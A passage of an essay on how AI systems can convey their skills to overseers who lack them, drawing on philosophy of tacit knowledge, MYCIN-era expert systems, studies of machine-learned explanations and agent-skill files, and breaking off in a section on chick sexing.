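# How AI systems can report their own skills to people who lack them

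## Why a report of a skill depends on who receives it

A self-report of an AI system is an account of how the system does something or what state it is in. The system may give the account itself, or researchers may produce it from the system's internals. Such accounts matter most when the system does a task better than the people who oversee it, since those people cannot check the work by redoing it. As receivers of the report, they have to understand, use or judge it without being able to do the task themselves. How well a report can serve them is partly a question about AI and partly an old question in philosophy about how much of a skill anyone can put into words, and for whom.

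The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi gave a formula for keeping a bicycle upright. When the bicycle tips by an angle α, the rider should steer into a curve on the side to which it is tipping, with a radius proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed. No human rides by working this out. The sociologist Harry Collins remarked that a robot with much faster reactions might, and the philosopher Tim Thornton quotes him in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (2013) to dispute what Collins concludes from this. Suppose such a robot existed and printed the formula when asked how it rides. A second robot of the same build could load the formula and ride, but a physicist who had never cycled could confirm that the formula is right and still be unable to ride.

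The printout is faithful, meaning that it matches what the robot computes. An adequate report must be faithful and also let its receiver do what the report is for, so the printout is adequate for the second robot but not for the physicist. A report can also help its receiver without being faithful. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) asks whether telling a beginner to look well ahead, and not down at the ground, counts as telling the beginner how to ride. The tip may well help, but if the robot offered it as an account of its own riding, the account would be false. A false statement that a system makes in a report without intent to deceive is a confabulation. Learners can benefit from a confabulation, so their progress is poor evidence that a report is faithful.

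Simulatability, a measure researchers use for explanations of models, is how well a receiver who has the report can predict what the model will do. It combines the report's faithfulness with the receiver's ability to understand it, because a low score can come from a false report or from a true one that the receiver could not follow. A further question, which concerns only faithfulness, is whether the system has privileged access to itself, meaning that it can report on itself better than an outside observer with comparable evidence.

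Reports of a skill can take at least five forms. A verbal rule is a general instruction in words, such as "if A and B, do C". Contrastive cases are two or more cases placed side by side to show the difference that matters. They often answer a question of the form "why this rather than that?", where "that" is the foil, the alternative the receiver expected. A worked example gives a particular problem and its solution. A demonstration is a performance of the skill without stated reasons. An interpretability-backed report is derived from a model's internal activity or checked against it, so it does not rely on the model's words alone. Researchers make one by reading activations, the lists of numbers that represent the model's internal state at each point in its computation.

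### Where words run out

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in doing something but cannot or do not put into general words. Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", gave the example of recognising a face. People can pick out a face they know from a million others, but they usually cannot say how. Another standard example is sexing day-old chicks. Most people who want to know how an expert does something would ask for verbal rules, but they may not learn everything they want to know that way.

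"Cannot or do not" covers two very different cases. Collins points out that the dictionary defines "tacit" only as unspoken, whereas Polanyi's sentence has a "cannot" in it, and Collins thinks the tension between the two runs through the whole literature. A trade secret is tacit only in the dictionary sense, since its holder could write it down. Thornton (2020), in *Tacit knowledge second stab*, adds that any account of tacit knowledge must show both that it is tacit and that it is knowledge. This is difficult because spelling out what the expert knows threatens to make it explicit, while insisting that nobody could ever spell it out makes it hard to say that the expert knows anything.

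Collins's own fieldwork shows how easily the knowledge half can be lost. In the 1970s he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser, which American laboratories already had working. Written sources were not enough on their own, and every scientist who succeeded had also talked to or visited someone who had built one. One detail passed on this way was the length of an electrical lead. It had to be short, and scientists who copied existing designs made it short without knowing why. Thornton doubts that this was knowledge of any kind, since nobody in the chain was sensitive to the length of the lead. That seems right, and it means that studying skill by watching what learners pick up can mislead, because a copy can work thanks to a feature that neither the teacher nor the learner knows about.

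In 1945, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave a reason why explanation in words must end somewhere. He was arguing against the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting a true statement and then acting on it. In Thornton's reconstruction, the argument starts by supposing that every piece of know-how consists in grasping some proposition, p. Grasping p is itself something a person can do well or badly, so it is also a piece of know-how and must consist in grasping a further proposition, q. The same applies to q, so there must be an r, and so on without end, and nobody could ever begin to act. Ryle avoided this regress by saying that intelligence can lie in the doing itself, with no further statement behind it.

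Philosophers still disagree about whether the regress argument works. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that know-how is knowledge of a fact. Knowing how to ride, for example, is knowing that *that* way of riding is a way for oneself to ride. On their account, someone has to be present to point out which way "that" refers to. Even if the regress argument works, it shows only that competence can't consist entirely of statements, which is less than some readers have taken from it. Statements can still be useful to a receiver who already has enough competence to apply them, though the argument doesn't establish how much is enough.

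Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument concerns the receiver more directly. He imagines a pupil who has mastered the natural numbers by all the usual tests and has learned to continue series of the form 0, n, 2n, 3n. The teacher gives him the order "+2", and past 1000 he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil says he went on in the same way as before. He understood the order as others would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". Going over the old examples does not help, because they all fit his understanding as well as the teacher's. A rule about what "the same" means does not help either, because he may understand that rule in some odd way too. Wittgenstein compares him to a person who naturally responds to pointing by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist.

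Examples have the same difficulty as words. A teacher who shows cases instead of stating rules can show only finitely many, and they fit more than one continuation. In an early book, Collins concluded that explanations always fall short and that something unspoken and social must fill the gap. Thornton, following the philosopher John McDowell, thinks this reverses Wittgenstein's point. When Wittgenstein's imaginary opponent asks whether the teacher leaves the pupil to guess the essential thing, Wittgenstein answers that the teacher gives the pupil every explanation he could give himself. People who share a practice, meaning a shared way of doing and judging things that lets them see what a rule or an example requires, can follow a signpost without first interpreting it. The pupil who writes 1004 is outside the practice, so an order that is fully explicit for his classmates is not explicit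 for him.

### Showing what one cannot codify

Thornton and Neil Gascoigne distinguish codifying knowledge, which means stating it in general terms that do not depend on the situation, from articulating it, which means conveying it by any means, including pointing and showing. *Second natures*, a chapter of their book *Tacit Knowledge* (Gascoigne and Thornton 2013), sets out three principles. The principle of codifiability is that people can fully articulate all knowledge in context-independent terms. The weaker principle of articulacy is that they can articulate all knowledge in either context-independent or context-dependent terms. The third, which one might call inarticulacy, is that there can be knowledge that nobody can articulate at all. Gascoigne and Thornton defend articulacy and reject the other two.

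Context-dependent terms are words like "this", "that" and "thus". A person looking at a shade of paint that has no name can refer to it exactly as "that shade", but couldn't order it that way over the phone. Turner (2014) explains this in *Tacit Knowledge Meets Analytic Kantianism*, a hostile review of Gascoigne and Thornton's book. On their account, skills are like the shade. A skilled person conveys a skill in a situation, by demonstrating it and drawing attention to parts of the demonstration. The receiver also needs what they call "eyes to see", and Turner quotes a passage in which they require both a skilled teacher and a "learning-ready" pupil.

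Thornton illustrates this with béchamel sauce. A cook can follow a recipe, with measured ingredients and a set heat for a set time, or make the sauce by eye. To make it by eye, the cook fries roughly equal amounts of butter and flour together until the mixture looks right, which cooks the flour, and then stirs in milk a little at a time. After each addition the sauce becomes almost as thin as milk and then thickens again, gradually more slowly. If the cook adds too much milk, it will never thicken. So the cook has to judge when the thickening has slowed enough that one last addition of milk, together with the heat left in the pan, will give the right consistency when the sauce is served.

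This cook works from an understanding of dilution, heat and thickening, not from instinct, and applies those general ideas to the pan. But the ideas take the form "*that* degree of stiffness" and "*that* much more milk", which specify nothing outside the kitchen. The knowledge is tacit because the cook cannot codify it. It still counts as knowledge, since the cook applies the concepts correctly and can show another person how.

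How much someone learns from a demonstration depends on what they already know. Someone who has thickened a gravy may need to see a sauce made only once. Someone who has never cooked can't tell which details of what the cook is doing matter, and is probably better off with a recipe. They can make a sauce from the recipe, but it won't teach them the cook's judgement of when to stop pouring. Thornton says the audience must see the general rule in a few particular cases. Gascoigne and Thornton claim that people can in principle transmit to others everything they know. The words "in principle" matter because they assume a situation in which the teacher can point to examples and a receiver who is ready to learn from them. An overseer who lacks the skill may not be in that situation, and may not be ready to learn.

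### Three rival accounts

Followers of Polanyi think that this account leaves out his central idea. Meek's review of the book, also titled *Tacit Knowledge*, explains that for Polanyi all knowing has two layers. A person attends to one thing by relying on others, and has only what he called a subsidiary awareness of the things relied on. For example, readers rely on printed words to attend to an argument. When Meek asks her own readers to stop and look hard at a single word, they lose sight of the argument, because they cannot rely on the word and inspect it at the same time. She accepts that the subsidiary part may be put into words at another time. She can drive a friend to the airport while talking philosophy, and on another day she could teach the friend to drive. But on her reading, nobody can state the thing while relying on it. She also thinks that Gascoigne and Thornton have the question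 backwards when they ask how tacit knowledge can measure up to explicit knowledge, since explicit statements mean something only to a person who relies on them in this unspoken way.

Some human evidence supports her. Collins discusses the fact that skilled typists slow down when they consciously follow the rules by which they learned. Turner recalls the baseball player Chuck Knoblauch, who could not throw to first base if he thought about what he was doing. Thornton has a fair reply to the more general claim that recognition always rests on features the person is not properly aware of. A man who picks out his own raincoat may be attending closely to how the sleeve and shoulder look, and merely lack a tailor's words for it. To make the claim cover every case, Polanyi had to suppose that people have subsidiary awareness of traces in their own brains, which is hard to believe.

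It is unclear how much of Meek's point applies to AI systems. The interference in typists and infielders seems to arise because one person has to attend to two things. A researcher can record a model's activations without asking the model to attend to anything extra. But writing a report about itself is a second task for the model, with its own internal processes, and the report may or may not match how the model did the first task.

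Turner complains that Gascoigne and Thornton have redefined tacit knowledge rather than explained it. He uses an example from Stanley and Williamson. Hannah cannot ride a bicycle. Susan points at John, who is riding one, and says that *that* is a way for Hannah to ride. Hannah now knows something she could not have learned from a context-free text, but she still cannot ride. Turner argues that pointing conveys the capacity to recognise a way of doing something, but not the bodily skill, which people build through practice and feedback. Most people who talk of tacit knowledge mean the skill. He can cite Gascoigne and Thornton's admission that their account makes most of Polanyi's examples largely irrelevant. They have a partial answer. They do not think Hannah's case is typical, because a person who knows how to add can normally add, and they require a learner to have enough skill to see the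 import of what the teacher shows.

Turner seems to be right about the definition, and his point also has a practical use. Recognising a good performance and producing one are different abilities, and a report may give someone one without the other. A person who has to approve or reject an AI system's chess moves may need only to recognise good moves, while a person who wants to play better also needs to find them. So we can judge whether a report is adequate only once we know what it is for. Another of his papers, *Making the Tacit Explicit* (Turner, 2012), gives his own account of what people do when they state what they tacitly know. They build a statement for a particular audience, using their capacity to understand other people, rather than retrieving a sentence already stored inside them. This account also ties the report to its receiver, but without assuming a shared stock of representations.

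Collins starts with what he calls strings, which are bits of patterned matter such as ink on paper, sound waves in air or marks on a beach. Almost anything that is neither random nor featureless counts. A string has no meaning of its own. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a response to two reviewers, Collins explains that accounting for explicit knowledge in terms of symbols would risk circularity, because symbols already have meaning. He says a string can affect a thing in four ways. It can hit the thing, as when people used to flatten a swelling on a tendon with the family Bible. It can leave its pattern on the thing. It can mechanically change what the thing does or is able to do, as new code does to a computer. Or it can bring about such a change because a human being interprets it as meaningful. Which of these happens depends on both the string and the receiver. In Collins's example, a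 sergeant major shouts "'Shun!" on a parade ground. New recruits work out what the command means and come to attention. Trained soldiers come to attention by reflex, because training has changed how the same shout affects them.

Collins then treats explicit knowledge as transferred when strings give a receiver the ability to do something new. On this account, the cycling formula gives the skill of riding to one receiver and not to another, so there is no need to ask whether the formula "really" contains the skill. The account also suggests that a failed report can be fixed by changing either the string or the receiver. Its weakness, as Collins admits, is that he cannot explain why a string favours one interpretation over another. He uses the word "affordance" to cover this gap and calls it a bandage.

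Thornton objects that Collins's account leaves out knowledge. A skilled typist, a beginner who hunts for each key and a typing robot may all carry out the same process, but the typist knows tacitly where the keys are, the beginner has to look, and the robot arguably knows nothing. Collins counts mechanising a task as one way of making it explicit, so he has to say that a robot cyclist makes human cyclists' knowledge less tacit, even if the cyclists have never heard of the robot. Thornton calls this "action at a distance" and concludes that Collins has described tasks in the world, not what anyone knows about them. In his response to the reviewers, Collins concedes that he has not quite reconciled his claim that knowledge is "stuff" to analyse apart from human experience with his claim that only humans are knowers.

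The objection matters for self-reports because a correct account of a task may not describe how a given system does it. A cyclist who recites Polanyi's formula when asked how she rides states true physics but misreports what she does. An AI system could make the same mistake by giving a textbook explanation of its task, and a receiver who checked only whether the explanation was true would miss the error. Collins's point about transmission survives the objection, because we can find out whether a string gives its receiver a new ability without settling who knows what.

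### What each view predicts

If the principle of codifiability is true, one text can serve every receiver who knows its language, though the text might have to be very long. *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* describes the engineer's picture of communication, in which even there sender and receiver need a stable, shared syntax for encoding and decoding. Apart from this shared language, the receiver's background should not matter. If a report failed, the cause would be a missing step, and adding it would repair the report for everybody. A worked example or a demonstration might be quicker to take in than the text, but it would add nothing to it.

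If part of a skill cannot be formulated even in principle, no form of report, whether rules, examples or demonstrations, will convey that part, however well prepared the receivers are. Some receivers might still match the expert after years of practice, but because of the practice and not the report. This prediction is hard to confirm, because a bad report would produce the same shortfall. It gains support only after several forms of report have failed with several kinds of receiver. Collins holds a limited version of it. He thinks that scientists can in principle explain the skills of the body, but that the knowledge people pick up only by living in a society will resist explication for the foreseeable future.

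If articulation is relative to a practice, as Gascoigne and Thornton believe, a report's success should depend on how well its form suits the receiver. The same report should work for someone inside the practice and fail for an equally clever person outside it. Changing the report's form should sometimes help a receiver when adding more words does not. Training the receiver should also improve the result, even if the report stays the same.

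This last view fits everyday experience best, but it is also the hardest to disprove, because its defenders can explain any report's success or failure by whether the receiver had the ability to understand it. Researchers can test the view only if they find out what receivers can do before giving them the report, predict which form of report should work for them, and then measure what the report added.

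## Verbal rules: medical expert systems and explained programs

A machine whose whole skill consists of written rules can print them, which should make the skill easy to learn if people can learn it from words alone. Researchers have been trying this since the 1970s, first with rules that doctors supplied and later with rules that a machine learned from examples. The printed rules helped some people with some tasks, but they helped medical students surprisingly little, and in one experiment they made players worse at a simple game.

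### MYCIN and its students

MYCIN was a 1970s program that diagnosed infections and recommended drugs, using if-then rules from physicians. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* describes a consultation program that questioned a physician about a patient, an explanation program, and a program through which experts updated the rules. MYCIN mostly used a method that *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* calls backward chaining. It started from a goal, such as naming the organism behind an infection, looked for rules with a conclusion about that goal, and then looked for the facts those rules needed.

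William Clancey worked on GUIDON, a tutoring program meant to teach medical students from the same rules. The students had some medical training but could not yet diagnose these infections as well as the experts who wrote the rules. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of Clancey's 1983 paper *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, explains what went wrong. One of its main examples is Rule 543, which applies if a patient has meningitis, there is only circumstantial evidence about the organism, the infection is bacterial, and the patient is taking corticosteroids. MYCIN then gives some weight to three organisms, including *E. coli* at 0.4 and *Klebsiella pneumoniae* at 0.2. To use the rule, MYCIN only had to check the four conditions and record the weights.

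In a consultation that Clancey reproduces, MYCIN asks whether the patient is a compromised host, meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The user types WHY, and MYCIN prints a rule under which a patient who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed. A second WHY produces a rule connecting immunosuppression with steroids, and a third produces Rule 543. The program answers each WHY by showing which rule needs the fact and what that rule concludes. It cannot explain why steroids should point to *E. coli*, because nobody put the reason into the program.

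The reason is that steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. Clancey calls this kind of knowledge support. Students also need what he calls structure, which groups facts and diagnoses so that one rule connects with others. For example, steroids are one of several things that weaken a patient's defences, and the organisms in Rule 543 are all gram-negative rods, which are unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. MYCIN's rules included very little of this, not even the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

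To handle the next patient alone, a student also needs a strategy, a plan for what to consider first. Physicians might consider common causes before unusual ones. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the numbers depended on when people had entered them. The program raised alcoholism before steroids because the alcoholism rule, number 535, had a lower number. The rules contained some strategy, but it was implicit in the order of their conditions. Rule 535 also required the patient to be over 17, only because the people who wrote it assumed that children are not alcoholics. A student could easily mistake this for medical evidence about meningitis.

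Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that in April 1975, three months after joining the project, he wrote an essay called "Why is the Tetracycline rule so difficult to understand?" In the 1983 version, the rule is not to prescribe tetracycline to a patient under eight. It omits the reason, which is that the drug is deposited in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor who knows this can break the rule when the infection might kill the child, since blackened teeth then matter less, but MYCIN had no way to make that exception.

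When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, they very often could not, or did so only slowly and tentatively, so the experts had probably not left these reasons out just to save space. He thinks the intermediate steps had dropped out of their reasoning because those steps were the same for every patient. Ryle's regress gives a general reason why a rule book cannot supply everything its reader needs, but most of MYCIN's gaps were missing steps like these, which people could fill in with enough work. To rebuild the rules for teaching, Clancey and his colleagues spent many hours with the people who had written them, finding out what each condition was for.

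How much to add depends on the student. A full account of the tetracycline rule would soon reach the theory of chemical bonds, and most people are satisfied well before that. Clancey says an explanation must connect with concepts the person receiving it already has. He describes a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the usual course of an infection. For the alcoholism rule, the program printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the throat and mouth reach the lungs and makes the patient a compromised host. To follow this, the reader must already know that the organism in question lives in the mouth and throat and travels through the blood from the lungs to the brain's lining.

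MYCIN's printouts were faithful because the program ran on exactly the rules it printed. They could be adequate for a physician who already knew why steroids mattered and wanted to check whether the rule suited a particular patient, but not for a student learning to diagnose. Adding the medical reasons would help the student, but MYCIN never used them, so they would show why people wrote the rules rather than how the program reached its conclusions. Looking back in 1993, Clancey called such explanations "post-hoc design rationales". They don't prove that a rule is correct, but they help people understand why someone wrote it and how to improve it.

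NEOMYCIN, the rebuilt system, closed part of this gap. Clancey and Letsinger's *NEOMYCIN* presents it as an attempt to rethink MYCIN's knowledge and diagnostic strategy for teaching. The system had general instructions, such as to pursue unusual causes if there are any, and a separate record of which causes were unusual. It followed these instructions, so when it stated its strategy it was reporting what it did. Clancey bases his case on his analysis of MYCIN's rules and his experience of trying to build a tutor, not on students' test scores. His case shows what the rules left out, but not how much students would gain from having each missing part.

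### Rules that a machine learns and people study

In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed criteria that require such a measurement. *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) summarises his criteria for three kinds of machine learning. Weak machine learning uses data to improve a system's performance but cannot explain anything. Strong machine learning also produces symbolic knowledge that people can interpret. Ultra-strong machine learning must produce explanations that measurably improve people's performance on new cases beyond what they achieve by studying the examples on their own.

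The comparison with self-study matters because people learn a lot from examples without help. In a trial that measured players only before and after they read an explanation, some of that learning would look like an effect of the explanation.

Most attempts to meet the ultra-strong criterion have used inductive logic programming. A researcher gives the learner background knowledge and a set of positive and negative examples. The learner searches for rules that, together with the background knowledge, logically entail every positive example and none of the negative ones. People can read these rules because the learner builds them from relations that people supplied and already understand.

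Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, used a version in which templates limit the search. One template has the form P(A, B) ← Q(A, B), R(B), where the learner has to choose the relations P, Q and R. With noughts and crosses as the game, it can fill in the template as follows:

```
win_1(A, B) ← move(A, B), won(B)
```

In English, the rule is that a player can win in one move from board A if some move leads to a board B that is won. The researchers also supplied the concept of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. With this concept, their program MIPlain learned that X can win in two moves by moving to a board where X has exactly two pairs and O has none, since O can then block only one of them. An earlier program without this concept learned a rule that required searching through the opponent's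 replies, which is more work for a person. So MIPlain's rule was easy to use in good part because people had given the program the concept of a pair.

They first tried the explanations on undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school, and online workers, all playing noughts and crosses. The explanations had no consistent effect. The researchers thought that many adults already played too well to improve and that the pupils were overwhelmed. They then disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players take turns to claim nine territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. It has the same structure as noughts and crosses, but few players were likely to notice.

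The main analysis covered 58 online workers with middling scores on a first test, 29 of whom received explanations. Everyone learned the rules of the game and what a pair is. They answered 15 questions about the best move, practised on nine more with the correct answers shown, and then answered rotated and flipped versions of the first 15. During practice, the explanation group also saw text and highlighted boards that used MIPlain's rules to show why the right move was right and the wrong one was wrong. Before seeing the explanations, this group could therefore already play legally and spot pairs, and the researchers had measured how well they chose moves.

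On positions that a player could win in two moves, the explanation group did better afterwards than the self-study group (p = 0.028), though the groups had started out similar. The explanation group showed no such benefit on positions winnable in one move. On positions winnable in three moves, the groups again started out similar, but the explanation group got worse after the explanations (p = 0.005). The three-move rule is much longer. X must make exactly one pair, O's reply must leave X with no pair, and X must then be able to win from the resulting board by the two-move rule.

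To account for this pattern, Ai and colleagues propose a "cognitive window" with two limits, one of which is on how much a person can learn. A machine learner with m templates of at most j conditions each, and p relations to fill them with, can form about m^n · p^((1+j)n) programs of n clauses. The researchers treat people as searching a similar space, and set the limit at the largest n that everyone in a group can understand. They predict that an explanation from a larger space will do harm, because people pick up only part of it.

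They set n at four for a group of university students and at only two for the online workers. With four templates, two relations and up to two conditions per clause, an n of four gives 4⁴ × 2¹², or about a million programs. The three-move rule has seven clauses when written out in full, and the same formula gives about 34 billion programs of that length.

The other limit is the effort of using a rule, which they estimate by counting the symbols in every statement that someone must evaluate to apply it. A board with nine squares counts as ten symbols, one for the board and one for each square. A rule should help only if using it takes less effort than solving the problem with minimal knowledge. The one-move rule amounts to "find a winning move" and fails this test, so they expected no benefit from it. The two-move rule saves players from searching through replies and is short enough to learn.

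The window is a plausible explanation of the results, but the trial is weak evidence for its exact limits. The researchers estimated n from how much of the rules the same participants could describe in writing afterwards, so the limits were not measured independently. The trial also used only one rule of each length, and the three-move positions are harder in several ways besides needing a longer rule. A parallel trial with 13 students was too small to be conclusive, since its main comparison was between groups of two and seven.

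Most participants could not describe the two-move strategy well in writing, even if they had received an explanation. Among the online workers, only 2 of 37 answers from the explanation group met the researchers' standard, compared with 1 of 33 from the self-study group. In the student groups, the figures were 9 of 23 and 1 of 9. No one in any group met the standard when describing the three-move strategy. The explanation seems to have helped online workers choose moves without enabling many of them to say why.

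### Longer explanations with higher marks

People had to write the Island Game's text templates by hand, and each new task would need its own. Large language models (LLMs) can write explanations of any program with little human effort, and other LLMs can grade them. In the 2025 study, Ai and colleagues built LENS, a system that does both, and tested whether its explanations taught people anything.

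LENS first learns logic programs. In the main experiment, an inductive logic programming system called Hopper learned from five simple circuits in sequence, reusing what it had learned from each. Every circuit had batteries, gates and lightbulbs, and exactly one gate was faulty. Each test involved supplying extra power to a cable and checking whether the bulb lit up. If it did, the fault was in a part of the circuit that the extra power had bypassed. Hopper learned to identify which gates send all their output through a given point, to divide the gates into two groups on that basis, and to choose the test that makes the groups as equal as possible.

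Two language models trained on code then translated each program into plain English. A reasoning model, either DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, combined the translations into an explanation for people with no technical background. DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini graded the explanations from 1 to 10, using a short reference answer written by experts. Finally, human experts read the top-scoring quarter and chose one explanation for each of three lessons, putting correctness ahead of the score.

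In several comparisons, the judges rated LENS's explanations above those a reasoning model wrote by itself, especially when the programs' relations had no meaningful names. They also rated LENS's explanations above the older hand-written templates, which they marked down for lacking context and depth. The templates for the Island Game had already helped people to play, at least on two-move positions. No one tested LENS's explanations for that game on people, so they might have worked even better, but the judges' scores give no reason to expect it.

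For the human trial, the researchers recruited 150 people through the website Prolific and excluded six for taking too long. The remaining 144 were in three groups: 40 studied alone, 62 received LENS's explanations, and 42 received the experts' short reference answers. All answered practice questions in three lessons and saw visual feedback on their answers. For the two groups with explanations, the feedback also highlighted intermediate steps. The participants had to show that they understood the circuits, and questions with hidden instructions caught people who pasted the page into a chatbot.

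Everyone then chose a first test for each of 15 problems. Five were about circuits, five about finding a blockage in water pipes, and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works for all of them, so the pipe and list problems showed whether people could apply it beyond circuits. The score for each choice depended on how evenly it divided the possibilities. If the smaller group contains a fraction p of them, the expected information in bits is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Dividing six suspect gates into three and three gives 1 bit, while separating one from the other five gives about 0.65. The researchers rescaled the scores so that the best available test in each problem earned 1.

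The preregistered analysis found no significant difference between the three groups on circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). By Michie's standard, LENS had produced strong but not ultra-strong machine learning. The experts' explanations didn't help the participants as a whole either.

The researchers then divided people by their score on the first problem into a high group of 56 and a low group of 88. In the high group, people with the experts' explanations did better on circuits than people who studied alone (p = 0.046) and people with LENS's explanations (p = 0.038). Both differences were large, at about one standard deviation. People with LENS's explanations did no better than those who studied alone (p = 0.75). The experts' explanations had similar advantages in the other two tasks, but only after the researchers divided the results further by reading time and, for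 the pipes, by difficulty.

These subgroup results justify another trial but are too weak to rely on. Dividing 56 people among three conditions leaves fewer than 20 in each on average, and the researchers looked at several ways of dividing them. The first problem also seems to have come after the lessons. If so, the "baseline" does not measure prior ability, because a good explanation could have moved someone into the high group. The null result is also uncertain, because groups of 40 to 62 people could be too small to detect a modest benefit.

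Ai and colleagues suggest that LENS's explanations were too long and overloaded their readers, as the cognitive window would predict. The explanations were long. For the third lesson, the experts told readers, in effect, to note the sizes of the two groups for each test and choose the test whose smaller group is largest. LENS's version named four strategies, described five steps for applying them, with sub-steps, and then compared the method to a binary search. But the trial did not test the effect of length alone.

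The texts may also have differed in correctness. For the second lesson, the experts' text selects the gates whose outgoing cables all eventually lead to the test point. The LENS text that the experts approved instead selects the gates that get their power only from the test point. Both texts split a simple chain of gates in the same place, but they differ when a later gate gets power from both the test point and elsewhere. According to the LENS text, that gate may still be faulty after a successful test, even though the bulb could not have lit up if it were. If this reading is right, some participants received a wrong rule that the experts' review did not catch.

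The judges gave high marks to wrong explanations. One text that DeepSeek R1 wrote without LENS described a method that fails on many circuits, yet the three judges gave it scores of 8, 6 and 9. Their instructions asked them to consider accuracy, helpfulness, depth, creativity and level of detail, none of which measures what a reader can do after reading. The trial shows only that explanations with high marks brought no measurable gain. It does not show that judges preferred LENS's explanations to better ones by experts, because the judges used the experts' texts as references and did not score them.

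### Procedures that models write for other models

A language model that carries out tasks for a user can first load a file of written instructions, which developers call an "agent skill". *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) says these files should cover when to act, which rules of thumb and failures matter, and how to judge that a task is complete, as well as what can be done. Much of this is the strategy that Clancey found missing from MYCIN's rules, though the survey's definition does not explicitly include the reasons behind a step. The model that loads the file can usually do part of the task already, and its training is broadly similar to the writer's, so one might expect written rules to work well.

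Written rules help AI systems complete tasks when people have chosen the rules. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it on 87 practical tasks, with automatic checks of the results. The average pass rate was 33.9% without files of rules and 50.5% with files that experts had selected. The gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science but only 9.7 in mathematics and operations research, a difference the researchers attribute to how much the models had already learned about each field in training.

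On three of the combinations, the model wrote its own files before using them. Its pass rate was 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no files, although the expert-selected files had raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points on the same combinations. Some models never opened the files they had written, some spent effort on writing them that should have gone to the task, and some followed instructions that were wrong but confidently stated. *SkillGenBench* (2026) likewise concludes that models have difficulty extracting reliable procedures from documents and code.

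Models do better when they write procedures from records of attempts. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models attempt tasks in five areas, including household planning, spreadsheets and software repair. Five models then turned each of the six models' successes and failures into a procedure, which the original model used on new tasks. Performance improved in three quarters of the 150 combinations and got worse in a quarter.

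Models that were good at a task were not always good at writing about it. On spreadsheets, GPT-5.4 had the highest score of the six models without help, but its procedures brought the smallest average gain. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored far lower but wrote the most useful procedures. The same spreadsheet procedure added 1.8 points for one model and 9.5 for another. The small Qwen3.5-9B did worse with some procedures than without them, because they led it to attempt complicated spreadsheet operations that it could not carry out reliably. This seems similar to what happened to the Island Game players with the three-move rule, though Huang and colleagues did not measure anything like a cognitive window.

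They also tested whether GPT-5.4 could recognise a useful procedure by reading it. Across 151 pairs of texts, it chose the more useful one 46.4% of the time, no better than chance. When the two differed in effect by at least five points, it chose the better one only 15.8% of the time. Rewriting a procedure as a list, a checklist or prose made no significant difference. Texts that helped tended to name a specific cause of failure and what to do about it, such as calculating values in advance if a program does not evaluate spreadsheet formulas. Less useful texts gave general advice about clarifying the requirements first.

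Huang and colleagues derived three criteria from such pairs: whether a text explains how failures happen, gives specific actions, and lists risky actions to avoid. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 73.8% of the time when it used these criteria. That figure may be too high, because the criteria came from pairs in the same experiment. A better test was to give the criteria to the models that write procedures. Results improved in all nine combinations tested, by 1.55 points on average, while a generic list of qualities such as clarity, completeness and tone reduced performance by 0.59 points. Judges can apparently learn to assess a report for a given kind of receiver, but only after someone has measured what helps that receiver.

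Changing the receiver can also help. *Think with Skills* (2026) trained a Qwen3.5 model to turn written instructions into a pseudocode plan for the task before carrying it out. The model's success rate on SkillsBench rose from 35.0% to 62.0%. This fits the view that a reader needs some competence to apply a rule, but the training may also have made the model better at the tasks even without instructions.

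## Contrastive cases: teaching novices to sex day-old chicks

A short, correct rule is no use to a reader who cannot tell whether its conditions hold. This is often the main difficulty with perceptual skills, and a teacher can sometimes overcome it by placing cases side by side and pointing out how they differ. In 1987 two psychologists tried this with the sexing of day-old chicks, a standard example of tacit knowledge.

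### The sexers' reputation

Egg producers want to remove male chicks before paying to feed them, but a rooster's comb appears only about a month after hatching. In the 1920s, people in Japan worked out how to tell the sexes apart on the first day. The sexer presses the chick's vent open and looks at a pinhead-sized bump called the bead.

Thornton's *Tacit knowledge second stab* reports that a newly qualified sexer, after four to six weeks of instruction and practice, might sort 200 chicks in 25 minutes with 95% accuracy. Years of practice raise this to between 1,000 and 1,400 chicks an hour at 98%. A sexer with almost 40 years of experience told the Los Angeles Times (*It Isn't Over Easy*) that he sorted about 1,000 an hour at 99.5%. In Biederman and Shiffrar's *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), five professionals estimated their own best accuracy at 99.4% on average. These sexers were reporting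 their own accuracy, but they had reason to know it, since hatcheries paid them by the number of birds they sorted correctly. One hatchery in the 1960s paid one cent for each correct chick and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer with less than about 97% accuracy would have lost money.

*The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) explains that academics took an interest because sexers say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide. One said of a chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel". To philosophers this looks like knowledge without a justification, and to psychologists like a learned ability that introspection cannot reach. Farmers were impressed too, and an old article in Canadian Poultry Magazine quotes a letter asking whether the method works only for a few Japanese people with "an extra sense".

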